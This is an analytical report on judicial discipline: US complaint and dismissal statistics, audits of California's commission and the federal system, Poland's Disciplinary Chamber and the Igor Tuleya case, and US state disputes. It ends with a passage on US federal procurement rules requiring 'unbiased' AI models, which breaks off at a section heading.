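The table gives the main figures for three states and the federal courts. The California figures come from the California Commission on Judicial Performance. The federal figures come from U.S. Courts' *Judicial Complaints* (2025) and cover the year to September. The New York figures come from Powelson's *Complaints against NY judges hit all-time high for fifth year* (2026) and Abusive Discretion's *NY Judicial Conduct Commission Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Massachusetts figures come from the Massachusetts Commission on Judicial Conduct's *Commission on Judicial Conduct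 publishes Annual Report covering 2025 activities* (2026).

| System | Complaints | Went further than the first review | Ended in discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1,786 concluded | 103 investigated | 34 (1.9 percent) |
| New York | 3,363 received | 582 preliminary inquiries | 56 (1.7 percent) |
| Massachusetts | 1,296 received | 43 docketed | At most 3 (0.2 percent) |
| Federal courts | 1,857 opened | 3 sent to special committees | None recorded |

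California's commission closed 1,683 cases at intake and another 69 after investigating them. The remaining 34 ended in three public censures, ten public admonishments, nine private admonishments and twelve advisory letters. About 2 percent of complaints therefore led to discipline, compared with a third of those the commission investigated (34 of 103).

In the federal courts, chief judges dismissed 1,700 complaints in whole or in part. They classed 1,454 as merits-related and found too little evidence in 1,287. These figures overlap because a dismissal can have several grounds. Judicial councils denied all 644 petitions they ruled on for review of a chief judge's decision.

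The federal table records no suspensions, although Newman's colleagues renewed her suspension within the period it covers. Perhaps the compilers did not count a renewal as a new penalty. These figures have contained mistakes before. The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act Study Committee's *Implementation of the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980* (2006) found that the circuits had failed to report some of their special committees.

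New York's 56 outcomes consist of 25 public decisions and 31 confidential cautionary letters. In 15 of the public decisions, the judge resigned and agreed never to return to the bench. Another 13 New York judges resigned during an investigation without a final agreement and are not counted in the 56. California counted a case that included an agreement to resign as one of its three censures. In that case, Judge Michael Carrozzo had posed as a lawyer to help a court secretary with an insurance claim. Many outcomes in both states came from complaints filed in earlier years, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

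Massachusetts disposed of 44 docketed complaints and dismissed 41, four of them with an "expression of concern" to the judge.

### More complaints, fewer investigations

Complaints about judges have risen quickly. In California, they rose 44 percent, from 1,234 in 2016 to 1,778 in 2025, according to the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *10-Year Summary of Commission Activity* (2026). The share of cases closed at intake rose from 89 to 94 percent over the same period. In New York, complaints more than doubled in five years, from 1,504 in 2020, according to Powelson's *How NY's judicial conduct commission's work led to the arrest* (2026). Joseph Belluck, who chairs New York's commission, attributes the rise more to political polarisation and social media than to any decline in judges' behaviour.

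The number of investigations fell in both states, although it should have stayed about the same if Belluck is right and the extra complaints are mostly weak. California opened 161 inquiries and investigations in 2016 and 99 in 2025. New York opened 208 full investigations in 2023 and 141 in 2025, though it made a record number of preliminary inquiries and may now resolve more cases at that stage.

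Limited staff could also explain the decline. *Statement of Robert H. Tembeckjian* (2026), by the head of the New York commission's staff, reports that the commission had 63 employees in 1978, when it received 641 complaints and opened 170 investigations. In 2024 it had 52 employees and five times as many complaints. A commission in that position has to be more selective, and the statistics do not show whether it still selects the right cases.

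### Why a high dismissal rate proves little

Suppose two commissions each receive 1,000 complaints and discipline 20 judges. In the first, 20 of the complaints were justified, and the commission acted on all of them. In the second, 100 were justified, and the commission missed 80. Both commissions dismiss 98 percent of complaints, so the dismissal rate doesn't show that only the first is doing its job.

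The rate also depends on how many hopeless complaints people send. In California, 3.7 percent of cases ended in discipline in 2016, almost twice the share in 2025. The commission disciplined fewer judges in 2025, but even if it had disciplined 45, as it did in 2016, the rate would have fallen to 2.5 percent because it closed more cases.

A rate also gives every case the same weight. A table of outcomes would count Edward King, a Brooklyn judge, as one more resignation. In 2025 New York's commission received a complaint about him and found evidence of what prosecutors now call a multimillion-dollar fraud. His resignation in January 2026 ended the commission's power to investigate him. The commission passed its material to prosecutors, and the FBI arrested him months later.

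The annual figures are not enough to judge a commission, because they don't show how many of the complaints it dismissed had merit or how much misconduct never led to a complaint.

### Checking federal dismissals

The most thorough check of dismissed complaints against federal judges is twenty years old. In 2004 a congressman objected publicly that a chief judge had wrongly dismissed his complaint, and the Chief Justice appointed a committee under Justice Stephen Breyer to find out whether wrongful dismissals were common.

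The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act Study Committee, usually called the Breyer committee, examined complaints closed between 2001 and 2003. One sample of 593 deliberately included more complaints likely to have merit, such as those from lawyers. The committee chose another 100 at random. It also studied 17 complaints from 2001 to 2005 that had attracted attention in the press or Congress. It called a decision "problematic" if the chief judge had not followed the 1980 Act, usually by dismissing a complaint without checking it. It did not try to establish whether the accused judges had done anything wrong.

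The committee found problems in 20 of the 593 cases (3.4 percent), two of the 100 (2 percent) and five of the 17 (29 percent). In one case, a prisoner said an FBI agent had shown him an arrest warrant that a magistrate judge had signed while it was blank. The chief judge dismissed this as frivolous in a form order, although he could have asked the magistrate judge and the agent. The committee's standard was strict enough that it even faulted a chief judge for not checking a recording after a prisoner claimed that the judge's intern had impersonated the judge in court.

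The committee concluded that the system had no serious flaw in ordinary cases, but the error rate can be low across all complaints and much higher among the serious ones. If four complaints in a hundred deserve a proper inquiry, and chief judges mishandle two of those and no others, the error rate is 2 percent overall but 50 percent among the complaints that deserved an inquiry.

The result for the 17 publicised complaints fits this worry. The committee thought those cases were mishandled more often because they were complex and unfamiliar. Some may also have drawn attention because they were mishandled, as the congressman's complaint did. Seventeen cases are too few to settle the matter. Another reason for caution is that the committee's five judges had all been chief judges and were reviewing the kind of decisions they had once made.

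Binding national rules followed in 2008 and let the national Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability consider whether a chief judge should have appointed a special committee. The national committee also began to examine some dismissals itself. In *An Examination of the Judicial Conduct and Disability System*, Wheeler (2013) expected a repeat of the Breyer study to give results at least as good. He had helped run that study, so he was not neutral, but an earlier study with similar methods had found a comparable error rate of 2.6 percent. He also urged the national committee to publish summaries of its checks.

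The number of complaints has since grown from about 700 a year to 1,857, so the old error rate may no longer hold. If 2 percent of dismissals were still problematic, about 13 of the 644 that councils reviewed in 2025 would be, yet the councils overturned none. Chief judges may have become more careful, or the councils may be missing errors. One council missed an error in the Breyer sample. A litigant had accused a bankruptcy judge of treating minority lawyers worse than white ones, and the chief judge dismissed the complaint without addressing the allegation. The litigant repeated it in his petition, and the council upheld the dismissal without mentioning it.

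### The audit of California's commission

California's commission had operated for nearly sixty years before anyone outside it reviewed its work. According to IAALS, the legislature authorised an audit in 2016, but the commission went to court to protect its confidential files, and the audit could proceed only after a 2018 settlement.

The California State Auditor's *Commission on Judicial Performance* (2019) reports on 40 complaints that the commission had closed at intake. It found that the intake process was reasonable and that staff generally followed it. Staff lawyers have great influence at this stage. Over five years, the commissioners disagreed with 11 of the lawyers' roughly 5,100 recommendations to close a complaint without investigation.

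Investigations were weaker, and in 11 of the 30 that the auditor's staff examined, investigators had not taken all reasonable steps. In one case, a litigant said that a judge and a member of the court staff had kept his friends out of a hearing that should have been open to the public. The investigator accepted a written statement from the court staff, supplied by the judge, without interviewing them or asking whether a security camera had filmed the door. The commission closed six of the 11 cases, including this one, without discipline.

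The auditor did not weigh the evidence again, so these findings do not establish that 11 judges escaped the discipline they deserved. The missing steps might have cleared some of them. Sometimes there was no evidence to find. Transcripts or recordings would have helped in 16 of the 30 investigations, and in three of those their absence made it hard to prove anything.

The auditor's most important criticism was that the commission treated each complaint separately. It received 12 complaints about one judge's manner and bias in less than ten years and never investigated them as a pattern. Staff also used one code, for dissatisfaction with a judge's decision, on about 5,400 of some 7,400 closed complaints, whether or not the complainant alleged a legal error. The commission therefore could not list the judges repeatedly accused of legal errors, although such a list is the most likely way to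 find a judge whose bias shows only in rulings.

The commission has since changed how it investigates. Managers must now approve a plan for each investigation, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2016-137 Recommendation 4 Responses*. The commission's legal advisor also reviews a random selection of closed investigations every year. The auditor found the first of these reviews, in 2020, not thorough enough but was satisfied with the second, according to its *Report 2016-137 Recommendation 6 Responses*. But these reviews cover only cases that the commission investigated, and it closes 94 percent of cases before that stage.

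### Clerks who do not complain

The second unknown, misconduct that nobody reports, is harder to measure. The best evidence is a survey that the federal courts sent to their employees in January 2023 and published in March 2025. Aliza Shatzman, founder of a group that supports law clerks, wrote in Above the Law that 106 clerks described mistreatment in the survey, while clerks filed only three misconduct complaints that year. Above the Law's *Reassigning Judicial Law Clerks Is A Band Aid Over A Bullet Hole* (2025) goes further and infers that as many as 106 judges committed misconduct.

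The survey supports her general point better than it supports her numbers. Bloomberg Law's *Third of Surveyed US Court Staff Report Bad Behavior at Work* (2025) reports that 2,325 people who worked in judges' chambers responded, and that 4.6 percent of them said they had experienced harassment, discrimination or abusive conduct. That is about 107 people, which is probably where the 106 comes from. But chambers employ other staff besides clerks, and the figure does not show who was responsible for the conduct. The periods also differ, because employees who answered in early 2023 were mostly describing earlier events, while the three complaints date from 2023.

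In other results from the survey, employees blamed judges in 63 of 272 reports of harassment, 166 of 900 reports of abusive conduct and 49 of 290 reports of discrimination, according to KRDO, a local broadcaster. One person could report all three, so between 166 and 278 employees accused a judge. This is more than Shatzman's figure, though it includes people outside chambers, and several of them may have meant the same judge. Employees blamed managers and colleagues much more often, KTVZ reported. Nobody investigated these accounts, and half of the employees did not respond to the survey.

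Some of these people may have sought help in other ways. The federal courts have a separate procedure for employment disputes, and employees can also speak informally to a chief judge or a workplace relations officer. GAO (2024), Congress's audit office, counted 566 allegations of wrongful conduct that employees reported within the judiciary in the three years to September 2022, though not all of the allegations concerned judges. The Breyer committee concluded that chief judges deal with most of the difficult problems informally.

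A clerk's report can also be counted as a complaint opened by a chief judge. The federal table lists only two complaints from judicial employees in 2025. The clerk who reported Judge Ross is probably not one of them, because Chief Judge Pryor opened that case himself on 30 September, the last day of the reporting year. For his circuit, the table shows one complaint opened by the chief judge and none from an employee.

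Still, these other routes do not fully replace a complaint. The employment procedure can move a clerk to another judge but cannot discipline the first one, who will then hire new clerks. A clerk filed one of the two employee complaints in 2025 but withdrew it. According to Shatzman, whose group helped the clerk, court officials had said that the accused bankruptcy judge was resigning anyway.

Only 42 percent of the survey's respondents said they were willing to report misconduct, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Law.com has Less Than Half of Surveyed US Judiciary Staff Willing* (2025). Even on a cautious reading, far more employees believe that a judge mistreated them than file a complaint, though the survey cannot show how many of them are right.

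### Who complains, and what they cannot see

Litigants and their families and friends made 87 percent of the complaints that California concluded in 2025. Lawyers made 5 percent, and judges and court staff 2 percent. In the federal courts, litigants and prisoners made up 96 percent of complainants. In Tennessee, the losing side made 92 percent of the 79 complaints that the state's board received in March (*Board of Judicial Conduct Monthly Report*, 2026).

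People who lose a case have a reason to complain about the ruling, which helps to explain why so many complaints fail. They also see only part of what a judge does. Poor demeanour was the most common type of misconduct that California disciplined in 2025, with 20 of the 85 instances it counted. Rudeness may be judges' most common fault, but it is also the easiest for a litigant to notice, and a transcript may prove it.

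Litigants are much less likely to find out that a judge has discussed their case privately with the other side or left the work to clerks. If the misconduct suits both sides, as in the speeding case of Judge Johanningsmeier's friend, neither has a reason to complain. Lawyers and clerks see more, but they depend on the judge's goodwill. A litigant who suspects bias has also usually seen only their own case.

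Commissions can act without a complaint but rarely do. Only 2 percent of California's cases came from sources such as news reports and anonymous letters, and federal chief judges opened three cases on their own initiative.

### Data that would measure effectiveness

Repeating the Breyer study would be a good start. Reviewers from outside the commission would draw a random sample of closed complaints, including those closed at intake, and check whether the commission should have investigated them. The sample should include extra complaints from lawyers and staff. The reviewers should also report a separate error rate for complaints that made a specific, checkable allegation, to show how often the commission wrongly closes serious complaints.

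Commissions could also publish, without identifying anyone, how many judges draw repeated, similar complaints from unconnected people, and how many of those judges the commission investigated. The figures would have to account for the type of court, since family cases alone produced 30 percent of California's complaints.

To measure misconduct that goes unreported, the courts would need regular surveys that ask employees who mistreated them, when, and whether they told anyone. The Workplace Conduct Working Group (2025), made up of judges and court officials, intended its 2023 survey as a benchmark for later ones, but Shatzman writes that none has followed. GAO found in 2024 that the judiciary had no performance measures for its work on workplace conduct, and suggested that the judiciary also record the problems people raise when they ask for informal advice.

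Surveys of staff would still not show what happens to litigants. Lawyers could answer anonymous questions about the judges they appear before, and observers could visit courtrooms chosen at random. California's investigators already sit in on hearings, but usually only after someone has complained about the judge.

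## Discipline used for political control: Poland's Disciplinary Chamber

Complaint statistics in the United States mostly raise the worry that commissions discipline too few judges. Poland had a different problem between 2018 and 2022, when a new Disciplinary Chamber of its Supreme Court could suspend judges or end their careers. Two European courts found that the chamber was not independent of the politicians who had set it up. Law and Justice, the governing party at the time, built this system through several laws and defended most of them by pointing to similar rules abroad.

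### A new council and a new chamber

Poland's president appoints judges, but only from candidates whom the National Council of the Judiciary proposes. Under the constitution, the council's job is to protect the independence of the courts. Fifteen of its 25 seats are reserved for judges, whom other judges used to elect. The other seats go to the presidents of the two highest courts, the justice minister, a nominee of Poland's president and six members of parliament.

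A law of December 2017 let the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, choose the fifteen judges instead, and cut short the terms of the sitting members. In March 2018 the Sejm elected all fifteen replacements in a single vote. From then on, 23 of the 25 members belonged to the legislature or executive or were chosen by them.

Each candidate needed the signatures of 2,000 citizens or 25 judges, but Sejm officials refused to reveal who had signed. Poland's highest administrative court ordered them to release the lists in June 2019. The head of the data protection office then ruled that the lists must stay confidential, and they were not published until February 2020, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Reczkowicz v. Poland* (2021).

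The new council's first major task was to fill the Disciplinary Chamber, which another law of December 2017 had created. The council recommended twelve candidates in August 2018, and the president appointed ten of them on 19 September. A rejected candidate had appealed two days before the appointments, but once the president had acted on the recommendations, a court could no longer suspend them.

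The chamber's first judges had to be new appointees, although Supreme Court judges could normally move between chambers. The chamber had its own budget, and its members earned about 40 percent more than their colleagues. The government said the extra pay compensated them for giving up academic work. In *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union found no objective reason to deny judges in other chambers the same choice between teaching and higher pay.

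### Who investigated, and for what

The justice minister, who was also the chief prosecutor, appointed the disciplinary officer who investigated judges in the ordinary courts. In May 2018 he chose Piotr Schab. If an officer declined to open proceedings, the minister had thirty days to object. If he did, the officer had to open them and follow the minister's instructions. The minister could also appoint a special officer for a single case.

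Once an officer had drawn up charges, the president of the Disciplinary Chamber decided which of eleven regional tribunals would hear them. The law set no criteria for this choice. The Chamber then heard any appeal.

Polish judges had long been liable to discipline for "obvious and gross violations of the law". Before the reform, the Supreme Court had interpreted these words narrowly, so an ordinary mistake in a ruling was not an offence. The new chamber now interpreted them. In February 2020 it suspended a judge from Olsztyn who had ordered the Sejm to produce the lists of signatures supporting candidates for the council. The Sejm published the lists ten days later.

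A second provision, which left out the word "gross", allowed the Supreme Court to request disciplinary proceedings when it found an "obvious" violation of the law in a ruling under review, against the judge who issued it. Disciplinary officers also investigated judges for asking the EU's Court of Justice whether the new disciplinary system was lawful.

### The government's case

The Polish government's *White Paper on the Reform of the Polish Judiciary* (2018) argued that judges had almost exclusive control over appointments and the assessment of courts, and that they avoided holding colleagues to account out of group solidarity. It cited a survey in which only 24 percent of Poles thought judges were always or usually independent. It also objected that some Supreme Court judges had jailed opposition activists under martial law in the 1980s and had never been held accountable for it.

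The White Paper described several disciplinary failures. In 2012 the president of a court in Gdańsk took a call from a journalist posing as an official of the prime minister's office and discussed how and when to resolve a politically sensitive case. He was transferred to another post but remained a judge. Another judge lent money at 40 percent interest and harassed his debtors, but the time limit for disciplining him ran out. Prosecutors needed more than a year to have a third judge's immunity lifted so they could charge him with stealing electronic equipment.

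Of 322 disciplinary proceedings between 2013 and 2016, 166 ended in a penalty, and ten of those penalties were removal. Another 50 ended without a penalty for reasons other than acquittal, such as the expiry of a time limit. These figures support the complaint about delay better than the complaint about solidarity, since more than half of the proceedings ended in a penalty. They do not show how many judges were never charged, however, so solidarity may still have kept some cases from being brought.

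California's voters had heard a similar argument in 1994, when they ended judges' majority on the state's commission. Some of Poland's changes, such as longer time limits and lay members on some disciplinary panels, addressed the stated problems. But speeding up proceedings did not require the Sejm to replace all the council's elected judges at once, or the minister to give officers binding instructions in individual cases.

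### Igor Tuleya

The case of Igor Tuleya, a criminal judge at the Warsaw Regional Court, shows how the parts of the system worked together. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Tuleya v. Poland* (2023) gives the fullest account.

In December 2016 opposition members of the Sejm blocked the speaker's platform, and the governing majority moved to another room and passed the budget there. Opposition members said they had been kept out of the debate. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the session in August 2017, and that December Judge Tuleya ordered them to resume it. He held the hearing in public and let journalists record it, without objection from the prosecutor. In explaining his decision, he quoted witness statements and said that some members of the majority might have given false testimony.

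The same day, a news site published an interview with a member of parliament from the governing party. She said she hoped Tuleya would be the first judge to face proceedings in the new Disciplinary Chamber, which parliament had approved three days before.

Between August and November 2018, Schab's deputies asked Tuleya for written statements in five inquiries. These concerned a television interview in which he criticised the new council, two public meetings, the disclosure of information at the 2017 hearing, and his questions to the Court of Justice about the disciplinary system. A deputy also questioned him as a witness about another judge's similar questions and refused to let his lawyer attend. None of the five inquiries led to disciplinary charges, and Tuleya said nobody had told him they were over.

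Prosecutors meanwhile wanted to charge Tuleya with revealing secret information from an investigation, and they needed the Disciplinary Chamber to lift his immunity. One of its judges refused in June 2020, finding that the law had allowed Tuleya to open the hearing. On 18 November a panel of three reversed that decision by a majority, lifted his immunity, suspended him and cut his pay by a quarter. The minister had made Schab president of Tuleya's court two days earlier, and Schab enforced the suspension immediately.

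Tuleya refused to appear before the prosecutors because he did not accept that the chamber was a court. When they asked for permission to arrest him, another judge of the chamber refused in April 2021, finding no reasonable suspicion that he had committed a crime. The chamber had now ruled for him twice and against him once, so its members did not always do what prosecutors wanted, but the one ruling against him kept him from hearing cases.

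Other Polish courts ruled in his favor. The Warsaw Court of Appeal held in February 2021 that the chamber was not a court and that Tuleya was still a judge. A year later another court ordered his own court to let him work, but its vice-president, who was also one of Schab's deputy disciplinary officers, would not comply. In August 2022 a new president of Tuleya's court reinstated him, but Schab, by then president of the court above it, cancelled the decision.

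Tuleya returned to work on 30 November 2022, after a new chamber ended his suspension of just over two years. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had violated his rights to a fair trial, private life and free expression. Notes from Poland (2023) reported that the court awarded him €30,000 in compensation, and that a deputy justice minister declared the judgment had no binding effect.

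### What the European courts held

Two international courts examined the chamber: the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which applies EU law, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights.

The Court of Justice set out its test for an independent tribunal in *A.K. and Others* in November 2019. A national court has to consider the circumstances in which a body was created, its characteristics and how its members were appointed. The body fails the test if these factors together would give people reasonable doubts about whether politicians can influence it, directly or indirectly, and whether it is neutral. This resembles the test of appearances that American codes of conduct apply to individual judges, but it covers a whole institution.

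Poland's Supreme Court applied the test two weeks later and concluded that neither the council nor the Disciplinary Chamber was independent. The Constitutional Court declared a later resolution reaching the same conclusion unconstitutional, and the chamber continued to operate.

In *Commission v Poland*, decided on 15 July 2021, the Court of Justice applied the test itself. It accepted that a president may appoint judges and that a parliament may choose most members of a judicial council. The doubt came from the combination of a council remade before its term ended, a chamber staffed only with newly appointed judges, and the chamber's unusual pay and autonomy, all introduced during a wider overhaul of the courts.

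Poland had submitted about 2,300 pages of the Disciplinary Chamber's decisions to show that the chamber was impartial. The chamber had upheld 17 of 44 appeals by the justice minister (39 percent), close to the rate at the Supreme Court's criminal chamber, which had earlier upheld 6 of 14 (43 percent). The judges replied that their complaint was about how the chamber appeared, not about its decisions. The rates would have been weak evidence anyway, because they depend on which cases a minister chooses to appeal.

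The court also allowed judges to be disciplined for their rulings in exceptional cases, such as a deliberate violation of the law in bad faith, gross negligence or a refusal to decide a case. A possible error of law or fact is not enough by itself. California and Louisiana use similar tests. But the court found the Polish definitions of an offence too vague, and more dangerous because the body interpreting them was not independent.

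A week later, in *Reczkowicz*, the Strasbourg court ruled in favour of a barrister whose disciplinary case had gone to the chamber. It asked whether the appointment of the chamber's judges had manifestly breached national law, whether the breach affected a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure, and whether Polish courts had offered an effective remedy. It found that the council's lack of independence had tainted the appointments and that the barrister could not challenge them in Poland.

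### Fines, abolition and the position in 2026

The Court of Justice ordered Poland in April 2020 to suspend the chamber's disciplinary work. The chamber considered that the order did not cover decisions about judges' immunity, so it still suspended Tuleya that November. The court issued a broader order in July 2021. When Poland did not comply, the court fined it €1 million a day from that autumn, and halved the daily fine in April 2023. The Independent's *European court says suspension of Polish judge criticizing government* puts the total fines at about half a billion euros.

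Poland abolished the Disciplinary Chamber on 15 July 2022 and replaced it with a Chamber of Professional Liability. Five existing Supreme Court judges staffed the new chamber at first. The three who ended Tuleya's suspension had all joined the Supreme Court on the old council's recommendation. For the permanent membership, the president picked eleven judges from 33 drawn by lot. Members no longer all had to be newcomers, but the pool included judges whom the remade council had recommended. The fines continued for almost another year because abolishing the chamber met only part of the court's order.

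Law and Justice lost power after the October 2023 election, but its law on the council is still in force. The new majority passed a bill in 2024 to let judges elect their representatives again, but President Duda sent it to the Constitutional Court instead of signing it. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a second bill in 2026 (I-CONnect's *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland*).

The government then used the existing law differently. Its majority passed a resolution promising to respect judges' preferences (Notes from Poland's *Polish parliament pledges to take into account judiciary's picks for council* (2026)). Judges around the country voted on the candidates in a confidential ballot. On 15 May 2026 the Sejm elected fifteen new members to the council by 235 votes to 18, and the main opposition party boycotted the vote (Polskie Radio's *Poland's parliament elects judges to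 key judicial body* (2026)). Thirteen of the fifteen had the joint support of most judges' associations, according to MEDEL, a European association of judges and prosecutors.

The law also requires the list to include at least one nominee from each parliamentary group. XYZ's *National Council of the Judiciary reconstituted, but risks remain* reports that coalition members, who voted on the list as a whole, therefore had to accept Łukasz Piebiak, a deputy justice minister in the earlier government. The chair of the Sejm's justice committee feared that leaving him out would give the president a pretext not to recognise the council.

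The new council had passed 143 resolutions by September (Rzeczpospolita, *143 uchwały w 100 dni. KRS podliczyła, co udało się zdziałać*, 2026). But a future majority could ignore judges' wishes without changing the law, and the president can still obstruct appointments. President Nawrocki has refused 46 nominations and says he will not appoint or promote judges who question the status of colleagues appointed through the remade council, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Poland*. In July he appointed four Supreme Court judges, although the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, objected that this would deepen the legal crisis (Siekaczyński, *Nawrocki nie wycofał się po krytyce Żurka. Powołał nowych sędziów SN*, 2026). Żurek is a former judge whom Tuleya named in 2019 as another target of the authorities.

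### Three disputes in the United States

American politicians have also changed or used disciplinary bodies in ways that critics call political.

In 2016, Georgia's voters approved a constitutional amendment that abolished the state's Judicial Qualifications Commission and let the legislature design a new one. The State Bar, which had chosen three of the old commission's seven members, lost that power, and legislative leaders gained appointments. Supporters said the old commission had treated judges unfairly and pressured them into resigning. Critics saw the amendment as an attack on a body that had driven dozens of judges from office, and noted that one of the amendment's sponsors had resigned as a judge during a commission investigation. The new commission has ten members and separates investigation from hearings, as the American Bar Association's model rules recommend.

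At least one case brought by the new commission is hard to explain as political capture. The commission brought charges against Christian Coomer, an appeals judge who had been a leading Republican in the state house, and Georgia's supreme court removed him in 2023. This one prominent case does not show how the commission treats less visible judges with political friends.

The North Carolina dispute was about a single investigation. Justice Anita Earls, a Democrat on the state's mostly Republican supreme court, told Law360 in June 2023 that implicit bias affected how the court treated lawyers and that its law clerks lacked diversity. In August the state's Judicial Standards Commission opened an inquiry into whether she had broken the duty to promote public confidence in the courts. Her side saw the inquiry as punishment for criticising the court's majority, and noted that the Republican chief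 justice appointed the commission's judges. On the other reading, a judge who suggests without firm proof that her colleagues are biased damages confidence in their rulings, and a commission should look into it whoever the judge is.

Earls sued, arguing that the inquiry violated her freedom of speech and was already discouraging her from speaking. A federal judge refused to halt the inquiry. The commission closed the case in January 2024 without disciplining her, and she dropped the lawsuit. The commission's decision fits both the view that there was never a case against her and the view that the process worked.

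In November 2025 Texas voters changed the membership of the State Commission on Judicial Conduct. The state supreme court still appoints six judges, but the State Bar lost the two seats it filled with lawyers, and the governor now appoints the other seven members with the state senate's consent. Supporters wanted more public members on a commission they considered slow and lenient. Opponents objected that one politician now chooses a majority. Washington's governor also appoints a majority of that state's commission. The Texas commission has not worked under the new rules long enough to show any effect.

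A related Texas law may matter more. It lists persistent or wilful violation of the statute on setting bail as misconduct. That could be used to discipline judges who refuse to follow the law, but setting bail also requires judgment, and elected politicians often attack judges over their bail decisions.

### Telling accountability from control

Appointment by politicians does not by itself make a disciplinary body political. Politicians appoint eight of the eleven members of California's commission, more than the Texas governor appoints to his state's larger one. But several California officials share those appointments, and members' terms end in different years. In Poland, one parliamentary majority replaced all fifteen elected judges on the council in a day. The state of Georgia also replaced its whole commission at once, which is the closest American parallel to the Polish case.

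The definition of an offence protects judges less than it seems to, because its effect depends on who interprets it. Poland's offence of "obvious and gross violations of the law" did little harm while independent judges interpreted it, but the same words were later used to justify suspending a judge for demanding evidence. North Carolina's duty to promote public confidence is even broader. A narrow test for legal error, such as California's, leaves a hostile commission less room for abuse, but someone still has to decide what counts as bad faith.

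Review by an independent court can make up for some weakness in the other rules. In Georgia, North Carolina and Texas, judges outside the commission decide whether to remove a judge from office, but the Polish chamber was itself the final court of appeal. When other Polish courts ruled that it had no authority, the officials who ran Tuleya's court ignored the rulings, and he had to wait for parliament to abolish the chamber.

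Review comes too late to protect a judge if the investigation itself is the penalty. The Court of Justice held that the mere prospect of an inquiry into a ruling can put pressure on a judge. In February 2026 the European Court of Human Rights decided the case of Beata Morawiec, the head of a judges' association, whom the chamber had suspended after she criticised the reforms. The chamber later ruled in her favour, but that did not end her claim, according to *Morawiec v. Poland* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Poland for suspending a judge* reports that the court found violations of the same three rights as in Tuleya's case.

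But commissions must be free to open inquiries that end without discipline. California's commission disciplined judges in only a third of the cases it investigated in 2025, which doesn't suggest that the other inquiries were harassment. The inquiries into Tuleya were more suspicious because there were five in a few months, most of them about protected speech or a judicial decision, and an officer answerable to the minister ran them. Earls faced one inquiry into her interview, after an earlier one that spring into other remarks. Two inquiries are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to make a cautious judge decline the next interview.

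It is not known how much the pressure in Poland changed rulings. Many judges resisted openly, and those who gave in had strong reasons not to say so. Researchers could compare rulings in cases that mattered to the government before and after 2018, but the government also replaced court presidents and moved judges in those years, so the effect of discipline would be hard to isolate.

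## A government as enforcer: US rules on unbiased AI in federal contracts

Poland's governing party gained influence over who investigated and judged the country's judges. The US government writes, interprets and enforces an impartiality rule that applies only to the AI systems it buys. A company that breaks the rule can lose its contract but can still sell the same model to other customers.

### The two principles

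President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It bars federal agencies from buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, unless the models follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis, and to indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's only example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

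This exception lets a model write a campaign speech for a user who asks for one. It also covers judgments that users can easily discover, so vendors can comply by disclosing a model's specifications, test results or system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its answers). A developer that published a slanted instruction could argue that it had hidden nothing, but its model would still have to be a neutral tool.

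The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further, because a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it. Judges must appear impartial as well as be impartial, so lack of intent is no defence for them.

### From disclosure to termination

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its director, Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December. The memorandum repeats both principles but omits the reference to DEI. It exempts national security systems and models that agencies get under free open-source licences, though agencies should check the open-source models before using them.

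Enforcement starts with disclosure. An agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, its guides for users, and a "card" that summarizes the model's training, risks and test scores. The vendor must also offer a way to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

If the planned use justifies it, for example because the public will use the model, an agency can also request the system prompt, the content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with other governments' laws. Where practicable, it should not demand the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

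Since the memorandum was issued, every new request for bids on a language model has had to include terms on the two principles. Agencies should add such terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. By 11 March 2026, agencies also had to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a process for reporting violations.

The heaviest penalty is termination. Agencies should make the requirements "material", so that a vendor's eligibility and payment depend on them. An agency can then terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order first gives the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, so one bad answer is not enough to end a contract if the vendor is willing to correct it. If the agency does terminate, the order makes the vendor pay the cost of removing the system.

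M-26-04 does not define a partisan answer or set a deadline for dealing with a user's report. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, but the order has no end date.

### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff dated 8 May, turns the principles into a contract clause. It applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now it excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories, because the rules are hard to apply to research.

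The clause defines neutrality more strictly than the order does. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the system's default answers may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The government does not have to prove that the developer intended a slant, and the clause makes no exception for slants that the vendor discloses.

Vendors must test for systematic bias, using "prompt pairs" (matching questions from opposite political sides) where feasible. They must recheck compliance every year and warn the department before making changes that could affect neutrality. If the department finds material and systematic bias, the vendor must correct it at its own expense.

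If the department "reasonably determines" that a vendor has materially failed to comply, it can send a written notice. The vendor then has a set period to submit and carry out a plan to fix the problem. If that fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract. A poor evaluation can make it harder for the vendor to win later federal work. This range of penalties resembles the graded sanctions for judges. The clause does not mention the removal costs that the order wanted vendors to pay.

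### Who interprets the rule

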